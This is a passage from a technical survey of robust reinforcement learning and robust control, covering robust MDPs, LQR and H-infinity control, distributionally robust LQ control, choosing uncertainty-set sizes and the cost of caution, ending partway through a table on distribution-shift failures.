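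Liang and colleagues built a deep version of their algorithm, with a second neural network for α. They tested it on CartPole and on LunarLander, a simulated landing craft, with up to 60% of the lander's actions replaced by random ones or its engine power cut by up to 60%. The deep version matched the other robust methods, while the non-robust ones deteriorated quickly. Robust fitted Q-iteration did poorly on LunarLander, but Liang and colleagues gave both algorithms the same numerical radius even though the algorithms' uncertainty sets use different distances. The deep version uses two step sizes instead of three, and the convergence proof does not cover it.

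### Adding robustness after training

These methods all fix the uncertainty set before training. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) describes a way to add robustness to a trained agent without retraining any network. The agent must have learned a model of its environment as well as a policy and a value function. Before each action, the method uses the model to simulate candidate action sequences several steps ahead. It shifts each predicted state by up to a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the agent's value estimate, and picks the action that does best under these shifts. This corresponds to an adversary limited by a Wasserstein-type distance.

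The adversary minimizes the ordinary value function, because the agent never learned a robust one. Looking one step ahead amounts to one robust Bellman update of that function. Looking further ahead has no such interpretation and no formal guarantee, though it worked better in the tests.

Herremans and colleagues trained five agents each for Hopper and for Reacher, a two-jointed robot arm. They then changed Hopper's torso mass and friction, and Reacher's damping and gear ratio, one at a time and in pairs. The method reduced the performance loss in every case. On Hopper, the gain came from the adversarial shifts, since planning ahead without them often gave no benefit. On Reacher, planning alone accounted for much of the gain.

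The learned model is unreliable far from its training data, and the shifts push the simulation away from that data. The method therefore trains several models and stops a simulation early when their predictions differ too much. Without this check, performance on Reacher fell below that of the original agent. On Hopper, radii between 0.045 and 0.075 worked well, but a radius of 0.12 made performance worse. The researchers tuned the radius by hand until robustness stopped improving, so the results may be better than a user could expect against unknown changes.

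Planning took about 0.09 seconds per action on Hopper with a fast graphics card and a lookahead of 20 steps, and 0.015 seconds on Reacher with 5 steps. The simulated Hopper needs a new action every 0.008 seconds, so a real robot with the same timing would need faster planning to use the method.

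## Linear systems: robust LQR and H-infinity control

Robots, aircraft and chemical plants have continuous states, such as positions, speeds and temperatures, so a table can't list them all. Control engineers often describe these systems with linear equations. Their theory of robustness developed largely apart from robust MDPs, but they also plan against an adversary. With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the value function stays quadratic, so the planner can compute the solution exactly without listing states.

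### The linear-quadratic regulator

Let the state x and the control u be vectors, and let the next state be

x′ = Ax + Bu + w

where A and B are known matrices and w is random noise with mean zero. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the positive definite matrices Q and R set how much deviations and control effort matter. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimizes the long-run average cost.

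Suppose the future cost from state x is xᵀPx plus a constant. The controller then minimizes uᵀRu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu). Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −Kx, with the gain

K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

Substituting this back gives the Riccati equation, which is the Bellman equation for this problem:

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

The noise only adds to the constant, so the best gain does not depend on how large the noise is.

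In a one-dimensional example with every coefficient equal to 1, x′ = x + u + w and each step costs x² + u². The Riccati equation becomes P = 1 + P/(1 + P), so P is 1.618 and the gain is 0.618. The controller therefore removes about 62% of the deviation at each step. Its safety margin is wide, since the system stays stable even if the control acts up to 3.2 times as strongly as the model assumes.

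### Optimal controllers with tiny margins

Often the controller receives only noisy measurements of part of the state. If the noise is Gaussian, the optimal controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter and applies the LQR gain to the estimate. Engineers call this linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control.

In 1978, John Doyle showed that LQG control has no guaranteed stability margin. His counterexample has two states, one control and one measurement, and runs in continuous time. Let q be the weight on the state in the cost and σ the intensity of the noise acting on the state. If the control acts m times as strongly as the model assumes, the system is unstable whenever

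m > 1 + 1/(fd), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

An error of 6% in m is enough to destabilize the loop when q = σ = 1, and just over 1% is enough when q = σ = 60. Larger values of q and σ make the margin arbitrarily small. The filter causes the instability because it predicts the state with the wrong value of m. A continuous-time LQR controller that measures the full state stays stable for every m above 1/2.

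### A game against the disturbance

H-infinity control drops the assumption that w is random. Starting from x = 0, it requires that for every disturbance sequence with finite total energy Σ|w|²,

Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) ≤ θ² × Σ|w|²

The number θ is the attenuation level, which control papers usually write as γ. The smallest θ that satisfies the inequality is the H-infinity norm of the controlled system. It equals the largest factor, over all frequencies, by which the system amplifies a steady oscillation.

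We can find such a controller by solving a game. At each step, the adversary chooses w and gains the controller's cost minus θ²|w|². If the controller can keep the adversary's total gain at or below zero when the system starts at x = 0, the inequality holds.

Suppose the game is worth xᵀPx from state x. Once the controller has chosen u, write y = Ax + Bu. The adversary maximizes

(y + w)ᵀP(y + w) − θ²|w|²

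If θ² exceeds every eigenvalue of P, this function is concave in w. Its maximum is at w = (θ²I − P)⁻¹Py and equals yᵀP̃y, where

P̃ = (P⁻¹ − θ⁻²I)⁻¹

If some eigenvalue of P exceeds θ², the adversary can gain without limit. Otherwise the controller faces the LQR minimization again, with P̃ in place of P, which gives the game Riccati equation:

P = Q + AᵀP̃A − AᵀP̃B(R + BᵀP̃B)⁻¹BᵀP̃A

The gain is K = (R + BᵀP̃B)⁻¹BᵀP̃A. As θ grows, P̃ approaches P and the controller approaches the LQR.

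When measurements are noisy, the controller needs a second Riccati equation for the estimator. *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems* shows that a controller exists if and only if both equations have suitable solutions and the largest eigenvalue of the product of those solutions is below θ². The designer therefore cannot treat estimation and control as separate problems, as they can in LQG.

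### The scalar example

With every coefficient equal to 1, the game Riccati equation simplifies to

(1 − 1/θ²) × (P² − P) = 1

and the gain is P − 1.

| θ in the game | Gain | Average cost with noise of variance 1 | Level achieved | Tolerated model error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary (LQR) | 0.618 | 1.62 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.758 | 1.67 | 1.66 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.932 | 1.88 | 1.47 | 0.68 |
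| Limit at √2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The LQR gain already achieves level 1.90, so a designer who only needs level 2 could keep it. The game gives a more cautious gain because it minimizes the worst-case cost minus the penalty on the adversary's disturbance, rather than just meeting the level.

As θ falls to √2, P rises to 2, and θ² no longer exceeds P. A controller with a gain of 1 achieves this limit. The next state is then x′ = w, and the cost there is x′² + u′² = 2w², so the total cost is exactly twice the disturbance energy.

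No other controller does better, even with memory or a nonlinear rule. Suppose the disturbance first pushes the state to 1 and then adds just enough at each step to keep |x| from shrinking. If the control removes a fraction k of the state, the step's cost is (1 + k²)x² and the disturbance uses energy k²x², which is at most half of that cost when k is at most 1. If the control overshoots past zero, the disturbance needs less than half of the cost. Because |x| never falls below 1, the total cost grows without bound and the energy of the first push becomes negligible, so the ratio of total cost to total energy eventually gets arbitrarily close to 2 or exceeds it.

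The last column of the table comes from the small-gain theorem. Suppose the true system is x′ = (1 + δ₁)x + (1 + δ₂)u. The model error then acts like a disturbance w = δ₁x + δ₂u, and the system stays stable if √(δ₁² + δ₂²) is below 1 divided by the level achieved. The theorem also covers errors that vary over time or depend on past states. In the table, moving from the LQR to a gain of 1 raises the tolerated error by a third and the average cost by 24%.

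### Comparison with robust MDPs

An adversary who picks w afresh at each step, knowing the state and the control, acts like the adversary for an sa-rectangular set, but with a penalty in place of a radius. The penalty keeps the problem simple. With a hard limit |w| ≤ δ at each step, the worst next value in the scalar example would be P(|y| + δ)², which is not quadratic, and a linear controller would no longer be optimal. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) tests a learned policy for a hard Wasserstein ball against the explicit Riccati solution of a penalized problem. The two problems are closely related but not identical, so the comparison checks the shape of the policy but not its exact values.

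A limit on the disturbance's total energy couples the time steps, as does a limit on the number of times the adversary may depart from the nominal model. *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems* (Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings, 2025) solves the energy-limited problem for a finite horizon. The optimal controller is the linear H-infinity controller near the origin. Farther out it is nonlinear, and it approaches the LQR as the initial state grows.

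In the scalar example with an unlimited horizon, let α be the energy the disturbance has left. The worst total cost is the minimum of Px² + θ²α over all θ² of at least 2, where P depends on θ. The best gain is 1 when |x| is at most 1.73√α. It falls to 0.758 at |x| = 4.76√α and approaches 0.618 as |x| grows further. When the deviation is large, a disturbance with limited energy can add little to the cost, so guarding against it matters less.

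If A or B is unknown but fixed, the uncertainty is coupled, because the same matrix governs every state. One example is x′ = 2x + bu, where b is either 1 or −1. No fixed linear gain stabilizes both versions, and an adversary who picked a new b at each step could make |x| at least double every time. But if b is fixed, the controller can try one input, see which way it pushes the state, and use the right sign from then on. Memory helps here for the same reason as in the two-button example.

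Even testing whether a given controller tolerates such errors can be hard. Engineers describe several unknown parameters as a structured error and measure robustness with the structured singular value μ, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest structured error that destabilizes the system. Braatz, Young and colleagues (1994) proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* that deciding whether μ is at least a given number is NP-hard when some or all of the unknown parameters are real numbers.

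Braatz and colleagues start from the problem of maximizing a quadratic function over a box, where the function may curve upward in some directions and downward in others. They turn each variable and its range into an uncertain parameter of a control system, and the function into the system's response. The maximum exceeds a threshold exactly when some allowed error pushes the response past it. The problem remains NP-hard when uncertainty about unmodeled dynamics, which real systems always have, is added. They point out that upper and lower bounds on μ can still give good approximations for typical problems. The small-gain test gives one such upper bound by ignoring the structure of the error. Like replacing an uncertainty set with its rectangular hull, this is safe but sometimes far too pessimistic.

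### Exponential costs

The H-infinity game has the same solution as a problem with random noise and a risk-averse planner. *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (Jacobson, 1973) replaced the expected quadratic cost with the expected exponential of the quadratic cost. The optimal controller is still linear, but it now depends on the size of the noise and matches the solution of a quadratic game.

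Let β measure the aversion to risk. The planner minimizes the long-run average of

(2/β) × log E[ exp(β/2 × total cost) ]

which for small β is roughly the mean cost plus β/4 times its variance. In the scalar example with Gaussian noise of variance 1, one step gives

(2/β) × log E[ exp(β/2 × P(y + w)²) ] = Py²/(1 − βP) − (1/β) × log(1 − βP)

With β = 1/θ², the first term on the right equals P̃y², and the second term does not depend on the control. A planner with β = 1/4 therefore uses the same gain of 0.758 as in the game with θ = 2. Once β reaches 1/2, which corresponds to θ = √2, the expectation is infinite for every linear controller.

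Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, extended the link to the theory of all controllers that meet an H-infinity bound. Among these, the one that maximizes a certain entropy integral is the optimal risk-sensitive controller.

The duality between risk measures and penalized adversaries explains the match. Shifting the mean of the noise by w gives a distribution whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal one is w²/2. If the penalty is 2θ² per unit of divergence, the adversary's penalty for the shift is θ²w², the same as in the game. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent built a theory of economic decisions on this penalty. In their theory, households and policymakers have a single nominal model but suspect that it is wrong in ways they cannot specify, so they choose the policy that does best against a penalized adversary.

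### Policy search that preserves robustness

Policy gradient methods can also tune the gain K directly. For the ordinary LQR, the cost rises to infinity as K approaches the edge of the stable region, so small steps that lower the cost never leave that region. Such steps can, however, violate a constraint on the H-infinity norm, because the cost need not rise to infinity at the constraint's boundary.

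*Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) studies controllers that minimize an upper bound on the average cost while keeping the norm below θ. One of its objectives is the exponential cost above. In the scalar example with θ = 2, the constraint allows gains from 0.577 to 1.214. The objective is 2.32 at the best gain and only 3.44 at the lower end of this range, so a step that lowers the cost could still leave the range and lose the guarantee.

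They proved that two kinds of step avoid this if the step size is small enough. Both use the error

E = (R + BᵀP̃B)K − BᵀP̃A

where P̃ now comes from the adversary's best response to the current gain. The natural gradient method subtracts a multiple of E from K, and the Gauss-Newton method first multiplies E by (R + BᵀP̃B)⁻¹. From any controller that meets the constraint, both methods keep meeting it at every step and converge to the global optimum. After N steps, the average squared size of E is at most on the order of 1/N, and under a mild condition on the disturbance convergence is much faster near the optimum. Starting from the LQR gain of 0.618, full Gauss-Newton steps give 0.787, 0.759 and then 0.758.

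The ordinary gradient method has no such proof. Users also need a robust controller to start from, which may be hard to find for an unknown system. To learn without a model, Zhang and colleagues suggest solving the equivalent game, because nobody knew how to estimate one of the matrices in the natural gradient from trajectories.

A designer can also minimize the H-infinity norm itself, but this objective has kinks. In the scalar example, the worst disturbance is constant for gains below 1 and alternates in sign for gains above 1, so the slope of the norm jumps from −0.71 just below the best gain to 2.12 just above it. *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (2026) treats the case where the full state is observed and the learner can measure only the objective, not its gradient. *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search* (2026)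 treats controllers that receive only measurements, and *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) returns to the combined problem.

*No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) rules out suboptimal local minima in LQG when the controller has as many internal states as the system. This makes the optimal controller easier to find, but that controller can still be fragile, as it is in Doyle's example.

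### Learning from an estimated model

Engineers often have to estimate A and B from experiments. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proposed a three-step method:

1. Run N separate experiments with random controls and fit A and B by least squares.
2. Bound the error in each matrix, with a theorem or by resampling.
3. Choose a controller that performs well for every pair of matrices within those bounds.

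For a system with n states and p controls, the error bounds after N experiments scale as √((n + 2p)/N). They are wider if some directions of the state space barely respond to the controls or the noise. The theorem requires at least 8(n + p) + 16 log(4/δ) experiments for the bounds to hold with probability 1 − δ. That is 119 experiments for three states, three controls and 95% confidence.

The third step is a robust problem with a fixed unknown model, so the set is coupled and exact optimization is not convex. Dean and colleagues instead optimize over the system's possible responses to noise, which makes the problem convex but the controller somewhat more cautious. With enough experiments, the controller stabilizes the true system, and its relative excess cost over the optimum is at most on the order of √((n + p)/N), so halving the bound takes four times as many experiments. In their simulations,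 controllers designed for the estimated matrices alone often failed to stabilize the true system, even with plenty of data.

Those results assume that the learner sees the full state. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on the excess cost when the learner sees only noisy measurements. The bound depends on how sharply the cost changes with errors in the model's parameters and how precisely the data determine those parameters. It is large for variants of Doyle's example, so a system that is fragile under optimal control can also need a lot of data. The bound applies to every method that turns recorded data into a stabilizing linear controller, so giving the learner a longer history of measurements doesn't avoid it. Experiments that excite the parameters that matter most for control can help, as can redesigning the system, for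 example with different sensors.

Lee and colleagues also suggest that treating the estimated model as correct is optimal in the limit of unlimited data. This is consistent with the unstable controllers in the simulations of Dean and colleagues, because a model estimated from finite data can still be wrong enough to cause instability, which robust design protects against.

### Noise with an uncertain distribution

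A third approach keeps A and B fixed and treats the noise distribution as uncertain. In *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2023) let each noise distribution vary within a Wasserstein ball around a Gaussian. They proved that a controller linear in the measurements is still optimal over a finite horizon, even though the adversary may choose non-Gaussian noise. Their algorithm alternates between finding worse noise distributions and computing the Kalman filter for them.

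Linear controllers remain optimal for other ambiguity sets. *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets* (2025) proves this for Kullback-Leibler balls, and *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) extends the construction to more kinds of sets. *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator with Stationary Distributions* (2024) covers the infinite-horizon case.

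The protection this gives depends on which noise distributions are allowed. If the noise must have mean zero and be independent across steps, the adversary can only change its variance. In the scalar example, a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 around noise of variance 1 raises the worst variance to 1.21 and the average cost from 1.62 to 1.96, but the best gain stays at 0.618. Under these restrictions, robustness changes the controller only when measurements are noisy, because the Kalman filter depends on the relative sizes of the noise sources. It also doesn't protect against errors in A or B, which act like disturbances that depend on the state.

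*The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR* (2024) instead puts one ball around the distribution of the whole disturbance sequence. The noise can then be correlated over time, so robustness can matter even when the controller observes the full state. For long finite horizons, *Mean-covariance turnpikes in Wasserstein distributionally robust linear-quadratic control* (2026) studies whether the robust system stays near a steady pattern most of the time, a property that can reduce the computation.

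*The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) compares a robust controller built from N recorded noise sequences with one designed using the true distribution. For a linear controller and noise with mean zero, the cost depends only on the noise's covariance matrix. Within a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, that matrix can change by at most ρ(2s + ρ), where s is the largest standard deviation in any direction. The bound on the extra cost therefore grows linearly for small ρ and quadratically for large ρ.

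Their bound on the data requirement is far less encouraging, because the number of recorded sequences needed to keep the excess cost within a tolerance ε grows like 1/ε^d, where d counts every noise value over the horizon. With one state, one measurement and ten steps, d is 20, so halving ε multiplies the requirement by about a million. This upper bound is probably loose, because it requires the ball to contain the entire true distribution, while the cost depends only on the covariance matrix, which a learner can estimate with far less data.

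## Choosing the size of the uncertainty set and what caution costs

Most of the methods described so far take the radius of the uncertainty set as given. In practice the planner has to choose it, usually from limited data.

### From data to a guarantee

If the uncertainty set contains the true kernel, a policy's worst-case return over the set cannot exceed its true return. The worst-case return can therefore be too high only when the set does not contain the true kernel, which happens at most 5% of the time for a set with 95% confidence.

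The bound holds for every policy at once whenever the uncertainty set contains the true kernel, so it remains valid even though the planner chose the policy with the same data. Reusing the data this way would bias an ordinary forecast upward. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that the argument doesn't need rectangularity.

To choose the radius, we need to know how far observed frequencies can be from the true probabilities. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of outcomes. With n possible next states there are 2^n − 2 groups to check, leaving out the empty group and the full one. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error for each group, and adding up the bounds gives

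probability that the L1 error is at least ε ≤ (2^n − 2) × exp(−Nε²/2)

after N samples. Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε gives the radius

ε = √[ (2/N) × log((2^n − 2)/δ) ]

With 100 samples per state-action pair, 10 next states and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.45. If the bound must hold for all 50 state-action pairs at once, we can allow each a failure probability of 0.05/50 = 0.001, and the radius rises to 0.53. This is 0.26 in total variation distance, so even after 5,000 samples in total, the adversary can still redirect about a quarter of the probability at every step.

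The extra confidence increases the radius only slightly because δ is inside a logarithm. The radius shrinks slowly with more data, and reducing it from 0.53 to 0.1 takes about 2,800 samples per state-action pair. It also depends heavily on the number of next states. With 100 of them instead of 10, the radius is 1.23, out of a largest possible L1 distance of 2.

The bound is also loose. With 10 equally likely next states and 100 samples, the L1 error averages 0.24, about half of the 0.45 that the formula gives for one state-action pair. In *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (2018), Mardia, Jiao and colleagues proved a tighter bound for the Kullback-Leibler divergence and used it to tighten the L1 bound. The improvement is largest when there are many possible outcomes.

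All these radii cover sampling error only. Past data cannot limit how much the process will change in the future.

### Sets that are smaller than a confidence region

A set that contains the true kernel with 95% probability gives more than the planner needs. It bounds the expected next value from below for every value function, but the proof for rectangular sets needs this bound only for the robust value function of the chosen policy. Petrik and Russell (2019) argue in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that the usual sets are therefore needlessly large.

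Suppose a fixed value function's highest and lowest values differ by D, and we estimate the mean next value from 100 samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate exceeds the true mean by more than 0.19D with probability at most 0.001, however many next states there are. With an L1 ball set for the same failure probability, the adversary can lower the mean by up to 0.26D with 10 next states and 0.62D with 100.

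The difficulty is that the robust value function depends on the set, so the planner cannot know it before building the set. Petrik and Russell get around this with Bayesian statistics. Once the data are in, the computed value function is a fixed list of numbers, and only the true kernel is random. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw sample kernels from the posterior distribution, which combines the data with prior knowledge.
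2. For the current value function and each state-action pair, find the level that the mean next value exceeds in all but a fraction δ/(SA) of the samples, where SA is the number of pairs.
3. Build the smallest L1 ball that contains a distribution with a mean at or below that level.
4. Solve the robust MDP. If the new value function is not covered, add it to the list that the balls must cover and repeat.

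The loop may never finish. If it runs too long, the planner can use a simpler Bayesian set for each remaining state-action pair. This set is the smallest ball around the posterior mean that contains all but a fraction δ/(SA) of the samples.

Petrik and Russell aimed for 95% confidence in a test with a single update and five next states. The lower bounds from the Hoeffding sets and the simpler Bayesian sets never exceeded the true value, so they were more cautious than intended. The bounds from the value-aware sets exceeded it in 5% of the trials, which matched the target. In two complete MDPs, the value-aware sets gave tighter bounds than the others, but these bounds still never exceeded the true value, so they were too cautious.

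Behzadian and colleagues change the shape of the ball instead. They define a set's span as the largest difference in mean next value between any two of its distributions, and prove that a small span keeps the robust guarantee close to the best one possible at the same confidence. Their method therefore gives more weight to errors in the probabilities of very good and very bad next states, so the set allows only smaller errors in those probabilities.

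In their example, two common outcomes are worth 0.25 each and a rare one is worth −1. The data leave much doubt about how the probability divides between the common outcomes, but that division doesn't affect the return. With 80% confidence, they report a guaranteed return of −0.06 for a ball with equal weights and 0.16 for one with adjusted weights. An exact calculation gives 0.15 as the best possible guarantee, so the adjusted ball is close to optimal. The reported 0.16 is slightly above this limit, perhaps because it was computed using a finite sample of kernels.

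They also compared the two kinds of L1 ball on five test problems, at 95% confidence. The table shows how far the guarantee falls below the best nominal return, as a multiple of that return's size:

| Problem | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, adjusted | Hoeffding, equal weights | Hoeffding, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RiverSwim, a six-state test problem | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
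| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Controlling a pest population | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Pole balancing | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Adjusting the weights helps a lot in most of the Bayesian cases. Without a prior, most of the guarantees remain too weak to be useful. The Hoeffding version also requires the planner to choose the weights from separate data.

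### The price of caution in the machine example

Earlier, the break probability could rise by up to 0.3 under hard running and 0.05 under gentle running. We now vary the size of the uncertainty set but keep these two radii in the same 6 to 1 ratio.

| Radius for hard running | Radius for gentle running | Worst case, run hard | Worst case, run gently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 91.7 | 90.0 |
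| 0.029 | 0.005 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 84.7 | 88.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.033 | 78.7 | 87.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 73.5 | 86.1 |

The robust choice switches from hard to gentle running when the larger radius reaches about 0.029. The switch loses 1.7 if the nominal model is right, and this loss stays the same as the radius grows further because there are only two sensible policies. The gain from switching under the worst model grows from zero at a radius of 0.029 to 12.6 at 0.3.

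The choice of statistical bound can change the policy. If the estimate of 0.1 comes from N hard runs, its standard error is 0.3/√N, and a radius of 1.64 standard errors gives about 95% confidence. That radius falls below 0.029 after about 290 runs. The radius from Hoeffding's inequality takes about 1,800 runs to fall that low, because the inequality doesn't take into account that breakdowns are rare. With 1,000 runs, a planner would run the machine hard if they used the standard error, but gently if they used Hoeffding's inequality.

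### Where the pessimism comes from

A robust guarantee can be pessimistic because the radius is too large, the set is rectangular, or the planner optimizes for the worst model in the set. A simple calculation separates these effects. Suppose the forecast for some policy is too high by the sum of 100 independent, normally distributed errors, one per state, each with mean zero and standard deviation 1.

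| What the planner allows for | Largest total error |
| --- | --- |
| The average case | 0 |
| The 95% limit for the total | 16 |
| A single ball that contains all the errors with 95% probability | 112 |
| Separate limits that all hold with at least 95% probability | 329 |
| The rectangular hull of the ball | 1,115 |

The total error has a standard deviation of only 10, because independent errors partly cancel. A planner who wants 95% confidence for this one policy needs to allow for 16. The ball allows for 112 because it covers every combination of errors, including those that matter only for other policies. Limiting each error separately gives a rectangular set, in which all 100 errors can reach their limits together. Value-aware sets are also rectangular, which may explain why Petrik and Russell's sets were exactly right for a single update but too cautious in complete problems.

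Kumar and colleagues argue against rectangular sets by comparing volumes. A ball fills 79% of the smallest square around it in two dimensions, 52% of the cube in three, and 0.25% in ten. This share shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, so with many states, nearly all the models in the rectangular hull lie outside the ball. Most of them are near the corners, where many states have large errors at once.

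Comparing volumes exaggerates the loss, though. A guarantee depends on how far the set extends in the direction that hurts the policy, and in that direction the corner of an n-dimensional cube is only √n times as far from the center as the surface of the ball. For 100 states, that is a factor of 10, as in the last row of the table.

### Measured costs

Goyal and Grand-Clement measured the trade-off on two small problems, scaling returns so that the nominal policy earns 100 under the nominal model. One is a machine replacement problem with 10 states. The other has five health states and a state for death, and a doctor chooses among three drug doses, where higher doses earn less reward because they are more invasive. These are the results for s-rectangular sets in which each transition probability can be wrong by up to τ:

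| Problem | τ | Nominal policy, worst case | Robust policy, worst case | Robust policy, nominal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine replacement | 0.05 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 99.3 |
| Machine replacement | 0.09 | 85.5 | 86.6 | 97.8 |
| Healthcare | 0.05 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 91.5 |
| Healthcare | 0.09 | 31.5 | 38.7 | 89.6 |

In every row, the robust policy loses more under the nominal model than it gains in the worst case. In machine replacement with τ = 0.09, it loses 2.2 and gains 1.2. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely the worst case is and how much harm a low return does.

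The healthcare returns fall so much because the set allows extra deaths. If nobody would otherwise die, a 5% risk of death at every step roughly halves a return discounted at 0.95. A planner who knows that the risk of death is well measured should exclude kernels that add to it from the set.

Goyal and Grand-Clement also drew 10,000 random kernels for the healthcare problem, with each probability within 0.05 of its nominal value. These random errors were much less harmful than the worst case. The more cautious s-rectangular policy did worse on them, averaging 74.5, while the policy for a factor set averaged 82.1. The factor-set policy also matched the nominal policy both under the nominal model and in the worst case.

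### Percentiles and nested sets

The percentile criterion scores each policy by the return it achieves with, say, 95% probability under the posterior distribution, and picks the policy with the highest score. In the example with 100 errors, it would allow for a total error of 16 instead of 329. Its guarantee has to hold only for the chosen policy, unlike that of a confidence region. But optimizing the criterion is NP-hard in general, so Behzadian and colleagues use robust MDPs to approximate it. It also ignores how badly a policy does in the remaining 5% of cases, so slight and disastrous failures there count the same.

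Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use several nested sets, each with its own confidence level, to describe the random kernels discussed earlier. For example, an operator might be 90% sure that the break probability under hard running rises by at most 0.05, and certain that it rises by at most 0.3. Since only the mean kernel affects the return in their model, the operator can plan for the largest average increase, 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.075, rather than for a permanent increase of 0.3.

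### Weighing the nominal model against the worst case

In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2006) maximize

λ × nominal return + (1 − λ) × worst-case return

for a weight λ between 0 and 1. With the largest radii in the machine example, this planner runs the machine hard only if λ is above 0.88, because the possible loss of 12.6 is so much larger than the gain of 1.7.

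If only the rewards are uncertain and each state's uncertainty set is a polytope, their method finds the best policies for all values of λ in one run, so the decision maker can see the whole trade-off before choosing. In a machine maintenance problem, the policy with the lowest nominal cost averaged about 16.8 under the nominal model and about 29.3 in the worst case. The most robust policy had a nominal cost of about 18.8 and a worst-case cost of about 25.7, so it reduced the worst-case cost by 12% and raised the nominal cost by 12%.

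With uncertain transitions, the best policy may need memory. In Xu and Mannor's example, a process can reach a decision state by two routes. The safe action there yields a reward of 5, while the risky one yields 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. The first route leads to this state only in the worst case, so the safe action is better, with a reward of 5 rather than 4. The second route leads there under both models. If the two models are weighted equally, the risky action then averages 6 and the safe one 5. The best action depends on the route, so solving a Bellman equation over the current state alone cannot find it.

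### Improving on a policy already in use

A company with a working policy may care less about the absolute worst case than about whether a new policy is an improvement. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, maximize

min over P in 𝒫 of [ R(π, P) − R(π_B, P) ]

where π_B is the existing policy, or baseline. The result is never negative, because the planner can always keep the baseline.

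A more common test accepts a new policy only if its worst-case return beats the baseline's best-case return. Suppose both policies pass through an uncertain state worth either 10 or −10, and the new policy earns 1 more elsewhere. The new policy's worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is 10, so the test rejects the new policy. The regret criterion accepts it because it earns 1 more than the baseline under every model.

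This criterion is NP-hard to optimize even for sa-rectangular sets, because the adversary must use the same kernel for both policies. The best policy may also have to be randomized. Petrik and colleagues approximate the problem by treating the transitions under the baseline's own actions as known, which turns it into an ordinary robust MDP. The approximation is reasonable if the company has run the baseline long enough to measure those transitions well, but otherwise the safety guarantee may fail.

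The approximation usually gave the largest improvements in tests on a model of website customers and on energy trading with a battery. It used new actions where the model was accurate and kept the baseline's actions elsewhere. On the website problem, planning on the nominal model sometimes did much worse than the baseline when data were scarce.

The criterion is also conservative, because it never replaces a baseline policy that is optimal under at least one model in the set. In the machine example with the largest radii, an operator would keep the current policy whether it runs the machine hard or gently.

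### Breaking ties among robust policies

Sometimes many policies have the same worst-case return, so the robust objective ranks them equally. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which an agent earns a reward only after leaving its starting state. One action leaves with an unknown probability ξ between 0 and 0.5, and the other with probability 2ξ. In the worst case ξ is zero, so every policy earns nothing and is robust-optimal. But the second action is better for every other value of ξ. At ξ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, it earns 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the first.

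Abate and colleagues therefore also require a robust-optimal policy to be "best-effort", meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and strictly better under at least one. They prove that such a policy always exists for the s-rectangular sets they study, and finding one takes little more computation than robust value iteration. This tie-break doesn't reduce worst-case performance, but it can't help when the robust-optimal policy is unique, as in the machine example at any radius above 0.029.

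## Which safety failures under distribution shift the method addresses

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which an agent learns and those in which it later works. A robust policy's guarantee covers a shift only if some model in the uncertainty set describes the new conditions. Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a policy becomes robust only to what the adversary is allowed to vary. Some failures are much easier than others to express as transitions or rewards in the set.

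| Failure | How a robust MDP can express it | What the planner must supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical parameters change | A different kernel over the same states | A range for each parameter |
| An event occurs that never occurred in training | A transition with nominal probability zero | A state for the event |
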